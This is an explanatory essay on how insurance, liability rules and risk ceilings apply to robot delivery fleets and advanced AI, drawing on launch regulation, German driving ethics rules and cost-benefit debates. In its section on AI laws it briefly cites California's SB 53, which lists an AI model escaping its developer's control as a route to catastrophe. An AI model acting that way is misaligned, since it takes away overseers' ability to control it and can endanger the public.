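Measures to protect property have continued to save lives. Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to test electrical equipment, introduced a standard in 1996 for devices that cut the power when faulty wiring sparks. The American electrical code began requiring these devices in 1999. Trout and colleagues report that home fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though better wiring in newer homes could explain part of the decline.

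After states made employers compensate injured workers, insurers had to cover those payments, so they sent safety engineers into factories. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, but machines also improved over that period, so the insurers' work doesn't explain the whole decline.

Some precautions for a robot fleet reduce insurance claims, as sprinklers and locked doors do for a building. Braking earlier, for example, protects both pedestrians and parked cars. Calling an ambulance immediately after a collision helps only the injured person, and it may even raise the insurer's bill, because a badly injured survivor can cost more than a death. An examiner should look hardest at precautions like the ambulance call, because an insurer has the least reason to ask for them.

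### Whether insurers make good regulators

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers can do much of a regulator's work. Insurers must estimate how often harm will happen and which precautions are worth their cost, and they lose money when they are wrong. In 2022 Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz gave reasons to doubt that insurers can fill this role. Trout summarizes skeptics' examples, in which insurers undercut each other to win customers, failed to coordinate, and helped clients avoid liability through superficial compliance or by hiding information.

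Anesthesia is one of the better examples for people who think insurance can reduce injuries. The Closed Claims Project collected insurers' files on closed malpractice cases and used them to develop new safety measures. Trout and colleagues credit it with helping to sharply reduce deaths, and premiums fell too. The project worked by studying how patients were harmed, which an insurer has little reason to do if it only wants to win its next case.

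Insurers had less success with cyber insurance, which covers hacking and data theft. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that insurers relied on questionnaires that often missed how well a client had set up its defenses. They therefore based most premiums on revenue or industry, and a client that spent more on security often got no discount. When hackers broke in, the lawyers whom insurers supplied sometimes kept the causes out of the records so that nobody could use them in a lawsuit, which reduced the client's liability but did nothing to prevent another attack.

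Schwarcz and Wolff accept that self-driving cars are easier to insure than chatbots or software agents, because insurers can see and count crashes. But if a fleet's insurer can halve its payouts either by hiring better lawyers or by slowing the cars, it will still prefer whichever is cheaper.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan clients' systems continuously and require safeguards such as a second login step. Even crude premiums discourage some risk, because a company that does more of a dangerous activity pays more. But Trout agrees that insurers sometimes get a more reliable return from spending on lawyers than from spending on safety, and thinks the only real remedy is to change the law to make companies disclose more and to clarify liability.

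Trout's 2025 article argues that the case for regulation by insurance is strongest for catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers. Customers put little pressure on the company to prevent such accidents, managers tend to neglect rare disasters, and the company may be unable to pay for one. An insurer with a lot to lose has to study the causes, since it can't rely on thousands of small premiums to balance one enormous loss. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report had estimated once in 20,000 years.

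Trout therefore proposes requiring AI developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine accidents, preferably through a specialized mutual. Developers could not meet the requirement with a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents, but finished the research before joining.

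The proposal offers less to a pedestrian on Street B. Trout expects insurers to improve safety less when accidents are small, and a single broken leg is small by an insurer's standards. A mutual would also belong to the companies that cause the injuries, and those companies would gain from lower awards as well as from fewer accidents. Insurers have funded crash research and lobbied for airbags, but they have also sought lower awards, and one of their trade associations signed the brief attacking the verdict against Tesla.

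Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, makes the simpler objection that premiums are too small a share of a company's costs to force it to be safe. Suppose a robotaxi company spends $500 million a year, including $10 million on insurance. Fixing a braking fault would halve the premium, saving $5 million a year, but delaying a launch to fix it would cost $40 million, so the company launches with the fault.

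Koopman's objection is strong against relying on the price of insurance, but weaker against setting conditions for coverage. A company that must have insurance to operate can't treat a refusal of coverage as a minor expense. But a condition only works if the insurer is willing to lose the client and its rivals insist on the same condition.

### What insurers were offering in December 2026

Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so they covered injuries involving AI the same way as other injuries. The industry calls this silent cover. It accounted for more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026, according to Trout and colleagues.

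Insurers are gaining the option to remove that cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability policies, which businesses buy mainly to cover harm to outsiders. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes the broadest as removing cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third removes cover for bodily injury and property damage caused by a company's products or finished work. None removes cover for property damage while keeping it for bodily injury.

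W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use these exclusions or their own versions by April, as Rosanes (2026) notes in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (2026) counts 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions by the end of July, 2,369 of them in force. These are regulatory filings, so they don't show how many customers have lost cover. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion.

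A broad exclusion could apply even if AI played only a small part in an injury. If a contractor uses AI for one design decision on a balcony that later collapses, the insurer might refuse to pay the people who fell. Berkley's proposed wording goes further and would bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

How the standard exclusions apply to robots is less clear. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) quotes the definition of generative AI as a trained system that can create "content or responses". A robot's planner doesn't write text or draw pictures, but an insurer could argue that choosing a path is a response. Self-driving cars normally have separate motor insurance, which these exclusions don't change.

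*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of requests to exclude AI, but that general and product liability policies still cover injuries and physical damage from AI defects for now. Both can be true while older policies remain in force and insurers decide which exclusions to apply at renewal. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that the head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, has warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" and said that there have been very few claims so far.

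Other insurers have begun to sell explicit AI cover.

| Insurer | What it covers | Highest reported limit |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents | $50 million |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false outputs and breaches of regulations | $25 million |
| Munich Re | Performance below an agreed level | Not reported |
| Beazley | Voluntary shutdowns and regulatory penalties | Not reported |
| Cowbell, from January 2027 | The client's own losses and claims by others, including for bodily injury | Not reported |

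Beazley's cover for shutdowns, which Recamara (2026) describes in *Beazley launches cover for AI shutdowns, regulatory penalties*, could make outsiders safer. A company that suspects a fault in its robots will stop them sooner if the insurer replaces some of the lost income. Beazley's cover for penalties could have the opposite effect, because a company worries less about a fine that its insurer will pay.

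Some insurers also require clients to meet a safety standard. AIUC covers only clients certified under AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents, which includes outside testing every quarter. Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other standards and find that it alone requires systems to reach set scores in performance tests. Trout and two co-authors work for AIUC.

### Whether AI insurance prices injuries separately

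No AI insurance policy or standard appears to publish separate prices for covering injuries to outsiders and covering the client's own losses. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a single trigger, an "AI Incident", that can start payments for both the client's costs and other people's claims. Insurers may calculate separate figures internally, but outsiders can't use them to check whether a safer system got its discount for injuring fewer people or for reducing the client's computing bills.

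Ordinary car insurance already separates injuries from property damage. California requires most drivers to carry at least $30,000 in coverage for one person's injuries, $60,000 for everyone injured in a crash and $15,000 for damaged property, and American insurers commonly list separate premiums for injury and property damage. But they don't usually separate injuries to passengers from injuries to pedestrians, so no one can tell from these premiums whether a robotaxi company protects its customers ahead of outsiders.

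Motorcycles are cheap to insure despite their high death rate. Robotaxis may have the opposite problem and stay expensive to insure even as injuries fall. An underwriter quoted in Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) expects American courts to keep liability losses high. A company whose premium stays high after it makes its cars safer gets little financial reward for it.

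### Who would pay for a catastrophe

A fault in one widely used AI model could injure people through thousands of companies at once. Insurers normally rely on most clients not having an accident in the same year, so they are reluctant to cover this kind of loss. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, far less than it might owe after a disaster.

Several proposals would have the federal government pay for the largest losses. The usual model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which each nuclear operator buys private insurance, all operators contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, and the government provides a backstop. Trout and colleagues sketch a version for AI with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. CSIS recommends preparing a similar scheme but collecting better data on losses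 before setting its terms. The CSIS research received funding from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI systems.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) would first require AI developers to buy liability insurance. Weil argues that an auditor chosen and paid by a developer has a reason to be lenient, while an insurer loses money when it makes mistakes. Customers won't correct a lenient auditor if the people in danger aren't customers themselves. For losses too large to insure, Weil suggests making every leading developer pay a share when one of them causes a catastrophe, so that each has a reason to watch the others.

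The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They expect a market to develop as it did for cyber risks. If they are right, a backstop might never have to pay.

A government backstop would make compensation more likely but wouldn't necessarily prevent injuries. If taxpayers covered every loss above $500 million, a developer would save nothing by reducing a $5 billion disaster to a $1 billion one. If an industry pool covered those losses instead, a developer that paid a tenth of the pool's costs would have some incentive, because it would save $400 million, or a tenth of the harm prevented.

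### Terms an examiner should ask for

The fleet's insurer could adopt the following terms without waiting for Congress.

| Subject | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Separate figures | The insurer will state the premium, limit and expected number of harms separately for injuries to customers, injuries to outsiders, property damage and the company's own losses. |
| Limit for injuries | The limit will be at least $6 million per death, times the number of people one fault could kill before the company can stop its robots. Payments for property or the company's own losses will not reduce it. |
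| Incident data | The company will report every known injury and serious near miss to a public database, whether or not anyone makes a claim. |
| Discounts | The insurer will lower the premium only for fewer injuries per mile, or for precautions that tests show prevent injuries. |

Separate figures would show an examiner what the insurer expects to pay for each injury on each street. Publishing the figures would let residents and regulators see how little a death on Street B adds to the premium, though it wouldn't make the amounts equal.

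At $6 million per death, a $50 million policy covers eight deaths. If the company can first claim $20 million from the same policy to repair its own systems, the policy covers only five. A larger limit would cover more deaths but may weaken the company's incentive to prevent injuries, so the insurer should combine it with a deductible set as a percentage of each injury award.

The database should be open to people outside the insurance industry. CSIS suggests one modeled on American aviation, where pilots report near misses in return for confidentiality and some protection from punishment. Severe incidents would need a separate reporting requirement, because companies have the most reason to hide them. Any confidentiality should cover the report but not the robot's original logs, or injured people could lose the evidence they need to prove a claim.

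The rule on discounts deals with the problem that Schwarcz and Wolff found in cyber insurance. Suppose a company's fleet of robots injures 40 people a year and 20 of them make claims. The company could slow the robots, which would cut injuries to 20 and claims to 10. Or it could keep the same speed and persuade 10 of the 20 would-be claimants to sign away their rights on the sidewalk for a small payment, which would also cut claims to 10 but leave injuries at 40. An insurer that rewards fewer claims would give the same discount in both cases. To tell them apart, it would have to compare the company's reports with hospital and police records.

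If only one insurer adopted these terms, it could lose the fleet's business to a cheaper rival, so a city or state that licenses delivery robots should require the terms in every policy. It should also ask for the same figures from companies rich enough to go without insurance, since they have no policy for an examiner to review.

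## Setting limits on risk to persons that do not depend on the payer's costs

Liability rules and insurance terms can make hurting people more expensive, but a company can still decide to pay. If fast deliveries become profitable enough, an operator that owes $6 million for every death will speed up its fleet again. Lawmakers can instead cap the risk a system may impose on any person, or require it to protect people before property. The company then compares costs only among the options the law allows.

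### A weight and a ceiling

Suppose robots deliver in a neighborhood of 5,000 people and the company must choose their speed. A company that puts a weight on safety minimizes

cost of delay + *w* × expected deaths

where *w* is the sum it counts for each death. Under a ceiling, it minimizes the cost of delay only among speeds that keep every resident's risk below a set maximum. The figures below are invented and cover one year.

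| Speed | Cost of delay | Expected deaths | Total at $1 million per death | Total at $10 million per death | Same, if delay costs four times as much | Most exposed resident's risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | $0 | 0.05 | **$50,000** | $500,000 | **$500,000** | 4 in 100,000 |
| Medium | $100,000 | 0.02 | $120,000 | **$300,000** | $600,000 | 1.6 in 100,000 |
| Slow | $250,000 | 0.01 | $260,000 | $350,000 | $1,100,000 | 0.8 in 100,000 |

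With a weight of $1 million per death, the company picks the fast speed. At $10 million it picks the medium speed, but it returns to the fast one if delay becomes four times as expensive. A larger weight would only raise the cost of delay at which the company speeds up. A limit of 1 in 100,000 on each resident's risk allows only the slow speed, however much delay costs.

Speed limits already work somewhat like this. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that a town's speed limit implicitly settles how much risk society accepts in return for faster traffic. Their planner sometimes has to exceed its maximum acceptable risk, because a moving car must take some path even when every path is too risky. A delivery company can keep its robots in the depot, so a regulator can hold it to a firmer limit.

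### Germany's rules for unavoidable accidents

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by Germany's transport minister, published 20 rules for self-driving vehicles. Its members included a former constitutional judge, a bishop and senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The rules require vehicles to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person. In an unavoidable accident, they forbid any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. They also forbid the people who create a traffic risk from sacrificing anyone who isn't involved, and so oppose favoring customers over outsiders.

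Bird & Bird's *Guidance notes on automated driving published* describes the code as non-binding, but a 2021 German law made part of it mandatory for vehicles that drive without a human driver in approved areas. The Library of Congress's *Germany* (2021) says these vehicles need an accident-avoidance system that gives the highest priority to human life. If the system can't avoid endangering people, it must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

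The law is narrower than the code. The code puts preventing any injury ahead of preventing property damage, while the government's bill, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), gives top priority only to human life ("menschlichen Lebens"). For other harms, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake. A court would surely rank a broken wrist above damage to a car, but it would have to reach that result by interpretation. The bill's provisions on unavoidable accidents also leave out the code's protection for people who aren't involved.

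Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, criticize the law for not defining "personal characteristics", which leaves it unclear, for instance, whether a car may give less protection to a jaywalker than to someone obeying traffic law. They also want lawmakers to settle whether a car may hit one person to avoid hitting several. The code, written by a commission that included Lütge, forbids offsetting victims against one another but accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. According to CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, the law does not expressly prohibit taking the number of people into account.

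A larger gap is that these priorities apply only when a vehicle has to choose between two harms, which is rare. Most of the danger on Street B comes from the robots' speed, which saves the company time rather than preventing property damage. A robot could always steer into a parked car to avoid a pedestrian, as the German code requires, and still drive everywhere at full speed. Putting people before property therefore doesn't remove the need to limit how much danger the robots create.

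### Rocket launches

US rules for commercial rockets limit the risk to people separately from how much insurance a company must buy. *Safety Requirements*, in the government's online regulations (eCFR), sets the limits below, where a casualty means a death or serious injury.

| Who or what is at risk | Limit for each launch |
|---|---|
| The public as a whole | 0.0001 expected casualties |
| Any one member of the public | 1 in 1 million chance of becoming a casualty |
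| Workers at neighboring sites, together | 0.0002 expected casualties |
| Any one of those workers | 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a casualty |
| A critical asset | 1 in 1,000 chance that it stops working |
| A critical payload | 1 in 10,000 chance that it stops working |

Aircraft have a separate limit. A launch has to meet every limit, so a company can't offset extra danger to a town by better protecting a military satellite. The limits for people don't depend on their earnings or on how likely they are to sue.

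The insurance requirement does depend on money. Under eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates the largest loss to third parties that has at least a 1 in 10 million chance of happening. The company must insure against that loss, up to the lower of $500 million or the most coverage the market offers at a reasonable cost. The government takes responsibility for a further layer of claims.

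The estimate counts each casualty as $3 million, a figure that has not changed since 1986, according to the FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024). The committee, drawn largely from the industry that buys the insurance, wants to keep that figure, although it cites an average settlement of $5.2 million for a death in a small-aircraft accident. It also wants the FAA to ignore losses with less than a 1 in 1 million chance, which would reduce the amount of insurance the industry has to buy.

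If insurance were the only protection, that change could make launches more dangerous. But the casualty limits would stay the same, and a company would still have to meet them before launching. A city could regulate delivery robots the same way, by making their permits depend on an injury limit that doesn't change when premiums fall.

### Gross disproportion and "careful and competent" drivers

British law gives safety more weight than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers, and others affected by their business, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Courts read that phrase to mean that an employer can skip a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This reading comes from a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed.

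On the two streets, slowing down costs the fleet $0.30 a trip and prevents one death in 10 million trips, or $3 million per death prevented. If society values preventing a death at $2 million, an ordinary cost-benefit comparison favors driving fast. But if a cost is grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds twice the benefit, the company must spend up to $4 million to prevent a death, so it has to slow down on both streets.

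The factor of two is only an illustration, because Britain's Health and Safety Executive has never set a single factor. Evidence to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s suggested a factor of about 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The regulator's 2001 guidance, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, adds a ceiling, a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, above which the risk is generally intolerable whatever the benefits.

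Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The first aim is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting.

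Ministers must consult on the principles and put them before Parliament. In June 2025 the government brought forward small commercial pilots to spring 2026 and targeted the second half of 2027 for the full system. Until the principles are final, it will be unclear whether a vehicle must be safer for each group of road users or only for road users overall.

### Whether safety matters more than money

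Ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives equal weight to a dollar of injury and a dollar of profit. In his 2001 article *Reconciling Cost-Benefit Analysis with the Principle that Safety Matters More than Money*, the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld argues that a person's interest in not being hurt can deserve priority over someone else's interest in money, and that analysts can build this priority into cost-benefit analysis rather than abandon the method.

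The argument is strongest for outsiders such as the pedestrian on Street B, who gets nothing in return for the danger. Even if a company pays full damages after a death, the money can't compensate the person who died.

Kauppinen goes further and counts a harm only if it is serious enough compared with the harms on the other side, so a thousand crushed cars can't outweigh the injury to the cyclist's arm.

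A rule like that would be unworkable if it applied to every small risk. Each delivery creates a tiny chance of killing someone, and if no amount of money could justify that chance, every delivery would be illegal. Kauppinen is writing about unavoidable crashes, where serious harm is already likely. For everyday risks, a ceiling combined with a heavier weight on safety is more practical.

The main economic objection to such limits is that money spent on one risk isn't available for others. In a 1996 study, Tammy Tengs and John Graham examined 185 life-saving measures on which the United States spent about $21 billion a year. They estimated that moving the same money to the most cost-effective measures would save about 60,000 more lives a year. If a rule forces a city to spend $50 million to prevent one death caused by a robot, the city may not have the money to fix ten dangerous intersections.

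This argument works well for a public safety budget but is weaker for a private fleet, because the fleet's owners and customers are unlikely to spend their savings on a crosswalk for Street B.

### One value for every life

A regulator that sets a speed limit by comparing costs can at least use the same value for every person. Policy analysts usually use the value of a statistical life, the amount they assign to preventing one expected death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $137 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, the group would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used that value for 2024 and applies it regardless of income or age.

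At $13.7 million, slowing down is worth $1.37 a trip on either street, far more than the $0.30 it costs. A regulator would therefore require the fleet to slow down on both.

Using a single value for everyone's safety helps poor people most when someone else pays for the protection, but it can hurt them when they pay for it themselves. If a rule adds $200 a year to bus fares to prevent a small risk that low-income passengers would pay only $50 to avoid, those passengers would have preferred the cheaper fares. The law professor Cass Sunstein has used this kind of argument to support values that vary between people, but he accepts that the case changes when the people protected don't bear the cost, as with the pedestrians on Street B.

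Other economists object that one value per life ignores how many years a precaution saves. In 2003 critics attacked the US Environmental Protection Agency for an alternative analysis that valued the lives of people over 70 at 37 percent less. They called this the "senior death discount", and the agency then abandoned the lower figure. Counting years is reasonable when a hospital must choose between treatments, but a company shouldn't be free to drive faster past a retirement home because the residents have fewer years to lose.

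### Catastrophe thresholds in AI laws

California and New York have passed laws on advanced AI that include deaths and property damage in the same definition. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk partly as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The AI model must also contribute in a way the law lists, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used thresholds of 100 people or $1 billion, and later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

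Both laws treat 50 people and $1 billion as alternative thresholds, so neither sets a price of $20 million on a life, the figure you get by dividing one by the other. An incident that could kill 60 people meets the size test even if it damages no property, and a developer can't offset those deaths by protecting buildings. An incident that could kill 40 people and destroy $900 million of property meets neither threshold, although the combined loss would be $1.7 billion at $20 million a death.

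The thresholds also don't limit risk the way the launch rules do, because they only determine which dangers a developer must assess and describe in its safety framework. The developer can decide how much of that danger is acceptable. A fleet of robots that killed pedestrians one at a time, in separate incidents, would never reach the thresholds.

Whether an attack meets the property threshold depends on local wealth. If an AI-enabled attack destroyed 1,200 homes worth $900,000 each, the damage would be $1.08 billion, enough to qualify. The same attack on 1,200 homes worth $200,000 each would cause $240 million in damage and would qualify only if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, a threshold that is the same in both places.

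California's incident-reporting rules are more protective of people. A developer must report a loss of control over one of its most advanced models if it causes a single death or bodily injury. If it damages only property, the developer generally has to report it only if it meets another of the law's tests, such as the $1 billion threshold.

### Ways a limit can fail

Regulators often have to calculate a risk because they can't observe it. The launch insurance committee cites the fact that roughly 1,000 American launches since 1986 have injured no uninvolved member of the public as support for looser insurance rules. But if each launch had carried the current maximum risk, the expected number of casualties would have been only 0.1. Even at ten times the maximum, there would have been a 37 percent chance of no casualties. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that launches meet the limit.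 A clean record from a small fleet of robots would similarly be weak evidence that they meet a limit on injuries, and such a limit would do little to protect wheelchair users if nobody had tested whether the robots detect them.

A limit on average risk can also leave some people in much more danger than others. In the neighborhood of 5,000 people, the fast speed causes 0.05 expected deaths a year, an average risk of 1 in 100,000. A ceiling on average risk would allow that speed, although someone living beside the depot faces four times the average. The launch rules avoid this problem by limiting the risk to each person as well as to the public as a whole, but the individual limit applies to each launch separately. A person exposed to the maximum from 100 launches a year would face about a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death or serious injury. A city should therefore limit each resident's yearly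 risk from all fleets combined, rather than the risk per delivery.

Limits can also be too strict. A second industry committee, in FAA's *Launch Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee SpARC450 Recommendation Report*, complains that the FAA began counting danger to ships farther from the launch site without raising the total risk it allows, so some launches that met the old rules may fail the new ones. It adds that strict limits on flying over land push launches toward the same stretches of ocean, which concentrates the danger to ships there. The committee's members would save money under looser rules, but a limit that shifts risk from land to sea does not remove it.

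The same problem could arise with delivery robots. If a risk ceiling forced them off Street B and human-driven vans replaced them, more people might die. The German commission's code addresses this by allowing automated driving when it reduces harm compared with human drivers, even if some risk remains. A regulator could apply that test to the service as a whole and still set a ceiling on the risk to each resident, provided it applies the same ceiling to the vans.

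A limit protects people only if someone enforces it. American launch rules include an additional safeguard against rare disasters, which a company can meet by using a system for aborting the flight, proving that the vehicle is highly reliable, or showing that a foreseeable failure would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happened. The second committee argues that vehicles returning from orbit can't satisfy the rule in any of these ways. Blowing up a capsule would scatter debris, and proving its reliability could take 87,000 flights without a failure, when the FAA had licensed only 54 reentries. Companies therefore routinely ask for waivers, and the committee wants a single waiver that covers all of them. If regulators keep waiving a limit that nobody can meet, they should replace it with one they are willing to enforce.

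German regulators depend partly on manufacturers, who must certify that their vehicles meet the technical requirements. But the law also requires a vehicle's registered keeper to store data such as the vehicle's speed and position for studying accidents and near-accidents, according to the Library of Congress. The authorities can collect this data to monitor safety, so they can check how a vehicle behaved even if nobody was hurt or filed a lawsuit.

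Companies are unlikely to keep to such limits voluntarily for long. Berkey argues in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* that a carmaker must not, as a matter of fairness, be the first to sell self-driving cars that systematically put their occupants ahead of other people. Early buyers will probably be richer than average, so such cars would shift danger onto poorer people in ordinary vehicles. But Berkey also thinks competitors are probably allowed to follow once one company sells them. A legal limit would let a regulator stop the first company, so the others would not have to choose between following it and losing customers.
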